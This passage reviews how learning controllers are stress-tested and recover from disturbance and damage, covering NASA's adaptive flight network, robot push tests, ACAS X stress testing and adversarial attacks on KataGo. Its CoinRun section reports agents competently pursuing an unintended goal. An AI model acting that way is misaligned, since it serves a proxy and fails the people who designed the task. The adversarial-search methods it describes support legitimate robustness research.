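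To obtain these figures, the pilot moved the stick back and forth at increasing frequency. Engineers combined the plane's measured response with a mathematical model of the controller, with the weights fixed at their average over the maneuver. The margins with adaptation are therefore those of a fixed controller that approximates the one in flight. Bosworth checked the approximation using weights from different moments and found it reasonable.

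The weights did not settle, though, especially after the larger failures. When the pilot repeated the sweep at −1.5 without resetting the network, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit. The plane now followed the reference model more closely, but the higher loop gain had reduced the margin against a further rise in gain, and a resonance was beginning to appear at about 15 radians per second. The better tracking concealed the smaller margin, as it had with the one-gain controller. The table doesn't show it either, because it lists only the margin against a loss of gain, which improves when the gain goes up.

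The fast part of the sweep is unlike normal flying, but Bosworth notes that a gust or an abrupt evasive manoeuvre might affect the weights similarly. The network had no measure of its stability margin, so it would respond only once the plane was oscillating. Bosworth suggests including a margin measurement in the adaptation, or relaxing the reference model when the plane can't safely match it.

### A frozen tail surface and a learning pilot

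The second test froze the left stabilator, one of the two all-moving halves of the tailplane, at its normal position for level flight or 2° or 4° away from it. This is less drastic than Ashby's reversed ailerons, but a pitch command produced only half the usual pitching force and also rolled the plane. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). A rating of 3 or better counts as satisfactory.

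In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report pilots' ratings for moving into position and for holding it precisely. With no failure and no adaptation, pilot A gave a 2 for both tasks, while pilot B gave a 3 for moving into position and a 2 for holding it.

| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot | No adaptation | Adaptation |
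|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | A | 6 and 5, later 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Normal position | B | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 (roll 7) |
| 2° away | A | 2 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| 2° away | B | 4 and 3 | 3 and 4 (roll 7) |
| 4° away | A | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| 4° away | B | 4 and 3 | 4 and 4 (roll 4) |

The network did not consistently improve control. Pilots generally found that the plane responded better in pitch, and in one case the network reduced the unwanted roll from pitch commands by about 30%. But pilot B rated roll control 7 in two of the three adaptive tests because of pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections arrive late and reinforce the motion they are meant to stop.

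Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation with a model of the plane that used weights recorded in flight. One weight, which fed the plane's roll into the pitch correction, had grown large and distorted the roll response. Increasing a weight in the roll network would have compensated. The dead zone, which was meant to prevent drift, kept that weight from changing much because the roll errors stayed inside it even while the plane was oscillating.

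Another problem is that pilot A's ratings without adaptation improved with practice. On the first attempt with the stabilator frozen at its normal position, the pilot described a strong tendency to oscillate and gave ratings of 6 and 5. The tests were interrupted before the matching flight with the network. When pilot A repeated the task on a later date with the same failure, still without the network, the ratings were 3 and 3. The pilot had learned to fly the plane with the failure, and was unconsciously moving the stick diagonally to counter the roll that came with each pitch command.

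With the network on, pilot A's ratings were 3 and 3, the same as on the second attempt. If the flight with adaptation had followed the first attempt and received those ratings, engineers could easily have credited the network with an improvement of three points in one part of the task and two in the other. The pilot's learning also affected the network's learning, because diagonal stick movements make pitch and roll rise and fall together, which changes the data the network uses to adjust its weights. The network, in turn, changed how the plane responded, and the pilot was adapting to those changes.

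One solution is to let pilots practise with the failure until their ratings stop changing, then alternate flights with and without adaptation, preferably without telling them which is which. This isolates what the network adds for a practised pilot. In a real emergency, however, the pilot has probably never flown with that failure before, so the poor first ratings may be the more relevant baseline. Because each pilot can encounter the failure for the first time only once, measuring the network's value in an emergency would take a larger group, half of whom first encountered the failure with adaptation on and half with it off.

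### A revised network and later flights

NASA then redesigned the network and flew it on the same aircraft. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, traces the main fault in the first version to an input that came from the same error that drove the learning. The two usually had the same sign, so the weight tended to grow in one direction, much like the gain in $dk/dt = x^2$. Delays of about 0.05 seconds made this worse, because they caused errors that no weight could remove. The first version needed large dead zones and weight limits to contain the growth, and one of those dead zones blocked the roll correction.

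The new version replaced that input with the desired motion from the reference model and measurements of the plane's actual motion. It had one dead zone per axis of rotation instead of one per input, and the dead zone for roll was smaller than before. The weights now decayed at every step. To keep the network from overreacting to abrupt manoeuvres, the designers also divided its learning rate by $1+\sum_i r_i b_i^2$, where the $r_i$ are constants they chose. This made the network learn more slowly when its inputs were large.

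With the left stabilator frozen at its normal position, the results were:

| Controller | Average rating for precise formation flying | Largest roll rate error in a banking manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 4 | about 14° per second |
| First network | 5 | about the same or worse |
| Revised network | 3 | 7° per second |

The roll errors are better evidence than the ratings because they don't depend on anyone's opinion, although they still depend on how the pilot moved the stick. Burken and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few ratings to be definitive. The average rating of 4 without adaptation equals the mean of the 5, 3 and 4 from the earlier flights, so it seems to include pilot A's unpractised first attempt. Leaving that out gives 3.5, and the revised network's advantage shrinks to half a point. The engineers had also redesigned the network after studying this type of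 failure, so the flights are good evidence that they fixed a known problem but weaker evidence that the network would cope with damage they had not studied.

NASA has since returned to adaptive control, choosing it for the Space Launch System, a large rocket for carrying crews beyond Earth orbit. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes the controller's design as borrowing concepts from the X-15. NASA (2015) credits the new design approach with reducing the shortcomings that the X-15 accident exposed. A series of test flights in 2013 brought the controller closer to being ready for use. Jeb Orr, who helped analyse the accident, expects some of its lessons to apply to commercial suborbital craft, which are planned to re-enter fast, as the X-15 did.

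## Displacing trained controllers and searching for the worst disturbance

The NF-15B's network kept adjusting its weights in flight. Engineers freeze the weights of most policies when training ends, so a policy must learn beforehand whatever it needs to recover from a disturbance. Whether it does depends on the states it encounters in training.

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a policy, works by trial and error. The agent acts, collects rewards, and changes its weights to favour the actions that brought more reward. It learns only from the states it visits, and as it improves, it keeps to a few good routes. The network still produces an action in every other state, but training has hardly shaped that action. A poor action there tends to lead to an even less familiar state.

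### Game players off their usual path

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tested this with Amidar, an old video game in which the player runs along the lines of a grid. The player scores the first time it covers each segment, and the game ends if the player touches one of five enemies.

They moved the agent into two kinds of states. The first kind were states it could have reached but normally didn't. To create these, they let it play for 100 to 900 steps and then forced 10 or 20 random moves, or they started it from the middle of a game played by a human or another agent. The second kind obeyed the rules but could not be reached from the normal start. To create these, they wrote their own version of the game, in which they could shift an enemy, start the player somewhere else, or mark up to four segments as already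 covered.

The fully trained agent did worst when it started in a new place or with some segments already covered. It mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had covered anything. In one example, starting with a single segment covered cut the score to a tenth, even though it left the agent closer to finishing the level.

The altered games might simply have been harder, so Witty and colleagues trained separate agents on each alteration. With random starting places, the specially trained agent scored 90% of what the original agent scored in the normal game, and with covered segments 77%. Those positions were clearly playable. (With enemies removed, the specially trained agent managed only 14%, so a low score in that condition is hard to interpret.)

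The agent's network also estimated how much reward was still to come. These estimates were about right on the usual path but consistently too high away from it, and the errors were largest where the agent played worst. A tester therefore can't use such an agent's own estimates to tell whether a displacement has done harm.

Agents that began each training game with 50 random moves collected almost twice as much reward from the human positions and the altered starts as agents trained without those moves. Training for longer made the agent slightly worse in unfamiliar states. Both results fit the idea that training narrows the range of states an agent encounters. Amidar is an extreme case, though, because the game always starts the same way and the enemies move on a fixed schedule, so an agent can score highly by memorising a route.

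### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also keep its skills in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Running to the right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the reward had not favoured getting the coin.

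Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, as opposed to a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. To make the distinction exact, they compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first, $p_{\text{agt}}$, is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal $R$, averaged over possible goals. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}$, is its probability if the agent is following some arbitrary rule $d$. The weights $\eta$ reflect how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. If the reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old position was millions of times more probable if the agent was pursuing a goal than if it was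 following an arbitrary rule, while a path that got stuck was more probable under an arbitrary rule. The calculation is impractical for anything much larger than this grid world.

Testers need a baseline for how often an agent succeeds by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

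More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level and could then find it anywhere. But this fix works only if someone thinks of moving the coin. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape, which the training never specified.

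A measure of recovery has to include whether the machine still does its task. A test that counted only collisions or deaths would pass the CoinRun agent when the coin was moved, just as Battle's stability rule passed robots that spun on the spot.

### Pushing legged robots

Legged robots are a natural subject for displacement because a failure is easy to see. A tester has to set where the push lands, its force, direction, duration and timing. Force alone is not enough. A force $F$ that acts for a time $\Delta t$ on a robot of mass $m$ changes its speed by about

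$$\Delta v = \frac{F\,\Delta t}{m}.$$

*RecoverFormer* (2026) uses a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.27 m tall that weighs 35 kg. Pushes of 50 to 300 newtons hit the torso for 0.1 seconds from eight directions, with 200 trials at each force. The robot passes if it never tilts more than 45° and is standing stably again within 10 seconds. It recovered in every trial at up to 100 newtons and in more than 68% of trials at 250 to 300 newtons. The strongest push adds only about 0.86 m/s to the robot's speed. *ADP* (2026) pushes a walking humanoid from four directions and illustrates its results with a sideways push of 3 m/s, about three and a half times that change in speed.

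*HAFO* (2025) applies either a constant force or a one-second force from eight directions and raises it until the robot loses its balance. This gives a threshold for each direction instead of a success rate, which makes a weak side easy to spot. A force of 30 newtons for one second delivers the same impulse as 300 newtons for a tenth of a second, but the longer push gives the robot time to lean into it.

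The result of a push test depends on how a fall is defined as well as on the push. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), a larger Unitree robot braces itself with its hands after pushes of 300 newtons or more and then stands up. This counts as a recovery if the robot only has to end up standing, but as a failure if only its feet may touch the ground. In 10,000 trials starting from squatting, kneeling, sitting and lying positions, the same robot got up 93.4% of the time, taking 5 seconds on average. Most failures came from poses in which its limbs were trapped.

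Average recovery times can also be hard to interpret when they include falls. *ADP* counts the robot as recovered when its errors in speed and posture are back below fixed thresholds, and gives every fall a fixed penalty time. Its average recovery time was 47.9% shorter than that of AMP, a method based on imitating recorded motion, but some of that gain could come from fewer falls. If one trial in ten ends in a fall with a 10-second penalty and the robot recovers in one second in the rest, the average is 1.9 seconds, nearly twice the actual recovery time.

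Engineers commonly add random pushes during training as part of domain randomization, which also varies conditions such as friction and sensor noise. Training with pushes helps mainly against the kinds of push it includes. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot with pushes that came only from roughly in front or behind, and it was then easy to knock over from the side.

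### From random pushes to searched ones

Shi and colleagues also compared four standard push tests on a simple walking controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 50 kg. The pushes went up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. One test applied a constant random force, two changed the force every two seconds, and one gave a shove lasting 0.2 seconds. The robot never fell in 1,000 trials. The team then trained a second network to choose forces within the same limits, and the forces it chose knocked the robot over every time.

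Random pushes fail to find such weaknesses because a fall may take several well-chosen pushes in a row. In a related experiment, the learned adversary could also alter the robot's steering commands and could change its choices five times a second. It needed 1.38 seconds on average to make the robot fall, or about seven choices. If each choice had to be the right one of eight directions, a random tester would succeed about once in $8^7$ trials, or roughly two million. This exaggerates the difficulty, since many sequences probably work.

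The comparison is slightly biased against random testing. The standard tests held a force constant, sometimes for two seconds or longer, while the adversary could change it at every step in response to the robot's motion. A random test with equally fast changes would have been a better control, though it would probably also have failed, since rapid random pushes tend to cancel out.

Human testers did not do much better. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, and three succeeded.

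### Adaptive stress testing

An unrestricted search can always find some way to cause a failure. A car that swerves into oncoming traffic at the last moment will hit something, whatever the other driver's software does. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most probable failure. The method needs a simulator and a model of how likely each disturbance is. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ the state, the tester tries to maximise

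$$\prod_t p(x_t\mid s_t)$$

over all sequences that end in a failure. The tester is itself a reinforcement learning agent, with the reward

$$R=\begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure,}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one,}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at each earlier step.}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ measures how far the run stayed from failure, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. The penalty $-d$ scores a near miss higher than a wide one, so the tester can improve before it has found any failures. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among failures, the most probable one gets the highest total.

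Suppose that at each of three steps the air is calm with probability 0.9, gusty with probability 0.09 and stormy with probability 0.01, and that an aircraft fails after either one storm or two gusts. A sequence of one storm and two calm steps has probability 0.0081, and its log probabilities sum to $-4.82$. A sequence of two gusts and one calm step has probability 0.0073, and its sum is $-4.92$. The tester should choose the storm because it is the more likely way to fail. The sum for three calm steps is $-0.32$, so $R_E + d$ must exceed 4.5 for the tester to earn more by causing a failure than by keeping the air calm.

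Lee and colleagues used a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which also chooses moves in many game-playing programs. It repeats four steps:

1. Start the simulator afresh and follow disturbances tried before, preferring those that led to high rewards but giving some preference to those tried rarely.
2. Now and then, try a new disturbance instead.
3. On reaching a point with no record of earlier attempts, finish the run with random disturbances.
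4. Add up the rewards, update the record for every choice made on the way, and keep the best run so far.

The tester does not need access to the simulator's internals. Instead of choosing the disturbances directly, it can choose the seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the tester can replay them to return to any earlier point, and engineers can replay a failure to study it.

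### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The tester controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three.

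The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, and in 25 of 100 among three. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble and the tester then made them worse, so these figures are not accident rates. Plain random sampling found no near collisions in the same computing time.

The individual failures were more useful than the number of failures. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three were told to fly at the same vertical rate. The developers already knew of this rare fault and were working on it.

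Lee and colleagues also ran the two systems side by side and rewarded the tester for failures that occurred in only one. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 near collisions that ACAS X had and TCAS avoided, and 39 that TCAS had and ACAS X avoided. The 28 came from 10 starting positions and the 39 from 22. Comparing starting positions is probably fairer, because several failures from one start may be variations on the same event. ACAS X tends to alert later, which avoids unnecessary alarms but can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. The results contributed to the case for certifying ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in 2018.

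The "most probable" failures are the most probable according to the model. Some involved a sudden dive towards another aircraft, which Lee and colleagues thought even rarer than their model implied. The simulator left out the earlier traffic warning that real pilots would have received. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extends the method to self-driving cars, where a neural network found likelier failures than tree search did, and found them faster. It too calls for more realistic models, in this case of sensors and pedestrians.

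### Attacking and retraining a four-legged robot

Shi and colleagues kept their disturbances small but did not estimate how probable they were. Their main target was a controller that ANYmal had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest that its team won. The adversary could change the robot's perceived tilt by up to 3°, change its commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s, and push its feet with up to 15 newtons. Within these limits, any two disturbances together could make the robot fall, but none could alone.

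Shi and colleagues also had to reward their adversary for making the robot fail. When they rewarded it only for lowering the robot's own training reward, the robot walked badly but did not fall. They had to penalise abrupt changes as well, because the adversary otherwise flipped its outputs between extremes in a way no real sensor would.

False tilt readings and commands from the simulation also destabilised the real robot on a flat floor, though the experimenters stopped it just before it fell. When they limited the tilt error to 2°, the robot stayed up in both settings. The size of the disturbance was realistic, because the robot's ordinary tilt estimates were sometimes off by almost 3° on a flat indoor floor. This realistic size doesn't make a fall likely, since real errors would have to follow the right pattern by chance.

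As a defence, Shi and colleagues continued training the controller, with the adversary replacing random disturbances 5% of the time. A newly trained adversary then failed to topple the robot, even with tilt errors of up to 5°, and the robot followed its speed commands about as well as before. However, each search tends to settle on one kind of attack. When the robot had never trained with sideways pushes, the first adversary toppled it by pushing it to the left. After retraining, a second adversary toppled it by pushing it to the right. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee finding every weakness, and they did not attack the controller's 208 measurements of the ground ahead.

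### Beating superhuman Go programs

Go programs have faced more rounds of attack and defence. Two players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human in ordinary games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger until it is too late to save the ring.

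This "cyclic attack" won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. It could still win when KataGo examined ten million. The adversary nonetheless loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already added positions from the cyclic attack to the program's training. For the second, the researchers put a network through nine rounds of training an attacker and then training the network to resist it. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's original type of network. They then trained new attackers against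 each defence.

| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Attack | Games won by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | "gift" | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | cyclic | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | cyclic | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | cyclic | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | cyclic, new attacker | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 4,096 | cyclic, new attacker | 4% |
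| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | cyclic, ninth-round attacker | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | cyclic | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' shorter account. KataGo needs to search only about 64 positions per move to play at a superhuman level. In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

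The defences worked well against attacks that the programs had trained on. The network from the nine rounds beat all eight earlier attackers, but it lost to a new attacker when it did little search, even though that attacker used less than 5% of the network's training computation. The new attacks mostly varied the size and position of the ring or the stones inside it. A human who understands the trick can easily handle such variations, so the network had apparently learned many examples without learning the general idea.

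Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays copies of itself rarely encounters these odd positions, so it has little chance to learn how to judge them. If so, KataGo has the same problem as the Amidar agent, though it is far more skilled.

KataGo now has transformer networks of its own, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that they play better and misread complicated fights less often. But KataGo was already strong in ordinary games, and the earlier transformer lost 78% of its games to a newly trained attacker. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with the program's creator, still lists circular groups among the weaknesses of Go programs. A proper test of the new networks would use a newly trained attacker.

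### What random trials and searches can establish

Random trials estimate how often a machine fails under a stated mix of disturbances. If Shi and colleagues' robot stays upright through 1,000 random pushes of one kind, its failure rate for that kind is very probably below about 0.3%. That rate can still hold even if a search topples the robot every time. The search proves that a sequence within the limits can topple it, but doesn't measure how often such a sequence would arise by chance.

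The gap between the harm done by adversarial and random disturbances can grow with the complexity of the task. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests agents that learned simple card games by playing against themselves, then removes some of their possible moves. In a game with 50 states, removing moves chosen by an adversary did 2.2 times as much harm as removing moves at random. In a larger version with 5,531 states, it did 4.8 times as much. Further training under the attack did not help the agents recover.

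An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence than a successful one. When adaptive stress testing finds no near collision, either none is reachable or the search missed one. Three of the attackers in the nine rounds of Go training did poorly against their targets, which made those targets look robust. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the attackers had got stuck, because the ninth attacker beat all of those targets. Mathematical verification can prove that a model has no failures, but it is hard to apply to large systems.

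A search can also give a number for comparing controllers. Shi and colleagues reduced the permitted force until their adversary could no longer topple the robot. The smallest force that toppled it was higher for a controller trained with random pushes than for one trained without them, and highest after further training against an adversary. Each figure is an upper limit on the minimum force needed, since a better adversary might topple the robot with less. The comparison is fair only if each controller faces an equally thorough search.

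Which method matters more depends on what will disturb the machine in use. A Go program or a security system faces opponents who can search for weaknesses and repeat whatever works, so one reliable attack is serious even if it would rarely occur by chance. A robot on a building site mostly faces accidents, but rare failures still matter when many robots are in use. A robot that falls once in 10,000 pushes has about a 90% chance of getting through a test of 1,000 pushes without falling, but a fleet of such robots that takes 10,000 pushes a day will average one fall a day.

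When a search finds a disturbance sequence that causes a failure, the tester can make small random changes to the sequence and count how many of the altered runs still fail. If most do, a range of similar disturbances causes the failure, and one of them could plausibly occur by chance. If hardly any do, the failure is mainly a concern where someone might cause it on purpose.

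## Damage to the machine itself

A robot that recovers from a push still has all its parts, so its old way of moving still works, but after damage that way of moving may fail. A machine that has lost a part can keep going because enough of it still works (graceful degradation) or because it learns to use what is left. To tell which, a tester can damage the machine with learning switched off, measure the drop in performance, then switch learning on and measure how much performance recovers.

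### Removing units from a perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a learning machine of the late 1950s, began as an attempt to explain how brains store memories. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) recalled looking for a mechanism that could account for the psychologist Karl Lashley's finding that rats kept much of what they had learned after losing parts of the cortex.

In a simple perceptron, each "association unit" receives signals from a few randomly chosen light sensors and switches on if the signals are strong enough. The weighted outputs of the active units are added together to choose between two answers, such as the letters E and X. Training changes only the size and sign of each unit's weight. Because many units contribute to every answer, Rosenblatt (1958) predicted that removing some of them would have little effect on any one discrimination but would begin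 to cause a general deficit in all of them.

Rosenblatt's later analysis makes it possible to estimate how gradual the decline should be. Let $\mu$ be the average total vote for the right answer across many randomly wired perceptrons, and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Both $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ grow in proportion to the number of units $N$, so

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \frac{\mu}{\sigma} \propto \sqrt{N},$$

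where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose perceptrons with 240 units are right 99.9% of the time. With 120 units left they should be right 98.6% of the time, with 60 units 94%, and with 30 units 86%. This assumes that the trainer reinforces the right answer on every example, whatever the perceptron does. Each unit's vote then depends only on its own activity, and cutting units out after training has the same effect as never having had them.

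H. D. Block described a test of this kind in the companion paper to Block, Knight and Rosenblatt (1962), *Analysis of a Four-Layer Series-Coupled Perceptron. II*. The test removed half, and then three quarters, of the association units from a 240-unit perceptron that had learned to tell E from X. Block plotted accuracy separately for each letter, against the 50% expected by chance. Separate scores are useful because a badly damaged machine may give the same answer to everything and so score 100% on one letter and 0% on the other.

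One machine is a small sample, though. In experiments Rosenblatt describes, two 240-unit perceptrons both learned E and X perfectly from clean images. With noise in the images, one still learned as well as before, while the other reached only about 75%. Randomly wired machines of the same design might differ just as much in how damage affects them.

### Circuits that learn around bad parts

A perceptron that loses units after training only gets worse. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff hoped that adaptive circuits would repair themselves. Their machine, called Adaline in *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960), was about the size of a lunch pail. An operator entered a pattern on sixteen switches. The machine multiplied each switch's signal by an adjustable gain, added the results and an adjustable constant, and based its answer on the total. To train it, the operator read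 the error from a meter and changed all seventeen settings by the same amount, each in the direction that reduced the error. Each setting's change removed a seventeenth of the error.

This procedure does not require anyone to know which parts work. If one setting jams, the other sixteen still remove 16/17 of the error, and a second round on the same pattern leaves only 1/289 of the original error. But the remaining parts limit what training can repair. If a gain is stuck at zero, its switch has no effect on Adaline's output, so no amount of training can separate two patterns that differ only in that switch.

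Widrow and Hoff also proposed using the circuit to combine the answers of several unreliable computers. The mathematician John von Neumann had suggested running several machines on the same problem and taking a majority vote. Widrow and Hoff's "adaptive vote taker" instead uses occasional test inputs with known answers to learn how much weight to give each machine.

Suppose one machine is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than using the best machine alone. A vote taker that learns to favour the best machine gets back to 90%. Widrow and Hoff described this as self-healing in a small measure, and reported from William Pierce's doctoral research that combining adaptation with spare machines could greatly lengthen a system's life. However, the vote taker needs questions with known answers,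 and it can also break.

### A robot that works out its own shape

The vote taker learns that a machine is unreliable but not what is wrong with it. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, tried diagnosis. Their four-legged robot had eight motorised joints and no advance knowledge of how its parts fitted together. It found a way to walk as follows:

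1. The robot made an arbitrary movement and recorded its sensor readings.
2. A program searched for simulated bodies that would have produced the same readings, and kept fifteen candidates.
3. The program looked for the movement on which the candidates' predictions differed most, and the robot carried it out.
4. The second and third steps repeated until the robot had made sixteen movements.
5. The program searched for a way of walking that worked for the best simulated body, and the robot tried it.

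The third step reduces the number of physical trials. If one candidate has a full left leg and another has half of one, moving the left leg rules one of them out. Moving the right leg may produce the same reading under both, so the robot learns little from it.

The researchers then removed part of a leg. The sensor readings no longer matched the model, so the program revised its best model and produced a different gait. For comparison, the researchers had the robot choose its sixteen movements at random. It found the right arrangement of body parts less often, and its models were less accurate.

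The comparison supports the method of choosing movements, but the evidence for recovery comes from one robot and one kind of damage. A missing leg segment is also easy to represent in a simulator that builds bodies out of segments. A worn gearbox would be harder to represent, and the program can't diagnose a fault that none of its simulated bodies can have.

### Gaits stored before the injury

In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a large collection of gaits before damaging it. The robot then searched for a gait that still worked, without first diagnosing the damage.

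They sorted gaits by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, allowing five levels per leg, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations. A program altered gaits at random, tried them on a simulated intact robot, and kept the fastest it found for each combination. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks, the map contained roughly 13,000 gaits.

The damaged robot first tries a gait that the map rates highly, walking for a few seconds and measuring its speed. If the gait is slower than expected, the program lowers its predictions for similar gaits as well. After one trial of gait $x_1$ with measured speed $y_1$, and ignoring measurement noise, the new prediction for gait $x$ is

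$$p(x) = m(x) + c(x,x_1)\,\big(y_1 - m(x_1)\big),$$

where $m$ is the speed in the map and $c$ is the similarity of the two gaits, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the map predicts speeds of 0.35, 0.34 and 0.28 metres per second for gaits A, B and C. The robot tries A and reaches only 0.10. B is very similar to A ($c = 0.9$), so its predicted speed falls to about 0.12. C is quite different ($c = 0.1$), so its predicted speed falls only to about 0.26, and the robot tries it next. The full method also favours gaits whose speed is still uncertain. The robot stops when its best measured speed is at least 90% of the best prediction for any untried gait. If C reaches 0.24, the search ends after two trials.

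The five injuries were a leg shortened by half, an unpowered leg, a missing leg, two missing legs, and a makeshift repair to the tip of a leg. The robot typically found a workable gait in under two minutes, within about a dozen trials. It then walked at more than 0.15 metres per second, three to seven times as fast as a standard hand-designed gait on the same damaged body. Undamaged, it reached about 0.32 metres per second, so some injuries still reduced its speed by up to about half. The researchers also tested a robotic arm with 14 different joint faults.

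The hand-designed gait is a weak comparison because it could not adapt. Cully and colleagues also ran more informative simulations, in which they removed or replaced parts of their method. A random search of the map did worse, and so did standard learning methods that started without a map, so both the stored gaits and the way of searching them seem to matter.

Like the homeostat, the robot tries settings until one works, but it starts from a map of good candidates instead of a table of random numbers. This makes the search fast but limits it, because the map helps with an injury only if it contains a gait that makes little use of the damaged part or happens to suit the altered body. The designers chose to sort gaits by leg contact, which makes the map likely to contain such a gait for leg injuries.

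### Patterns that grow back

Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020), in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, studied repair without any central search. They trained a grid of cells to grow into a small picture, such as a lizard, from a single starting cell. Each cell holds sixteen numbers, four of which set its colour and transparency. All the cells follow the same rule, a neural network with about 8,000 weights, which sees only the cell and its immediate neighbours. If $s_i$ is the state of cell $i$ and $n_i$ describes its neighbourhood, then at each step

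$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + b_i\, f(n_i),$$

where $f$ is the network and $b_i$ is randomly 0 or 1, so that only about half the cells update at a time.

The researchers trained the rule in three ways. In the first, they scored the picture only after a set period of growth, and many of the pictures later decayed or kept growing out of control. In the second, they often started training runs from pictures that had already grown, which taught the rule to hold them steady. When they erased part of a picture, some of these rules partially restored it, though nobody had trained them to. In the third, they erased random circular patches during training, and the rules became much better at regrowing the erased parts.

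Reliable repair therefore depended on training with damage, much as the legged robots resisted mainly the kinds of push they had trained with. Training with damage enlarged the region of attraction around the finished picture. Erasing cells is also milder damage than it looks, because it changes the system's state but not its rule, and every surviving cell uses a complete copy of that rule. Regrowing a lizard's tail in this way is closer to standing up after a shove than to walking on five legs, and it gives little evidence of what would happen if a tester altered the rule's 8,000 weights.

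### One controller for many bodies

Engineers can also prepare a walking controller for damage by training it on many different bodies. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained a single policy on a wide range of computer-generated legged and wheeled robots. The policy has a long memory of what it recently sensed and did, which carries over to the next attempt after a fall. It controlled real robots that it had not trained on and coped with added weight and failed motors. In extreme cases it fell at first and did better on later attempts.

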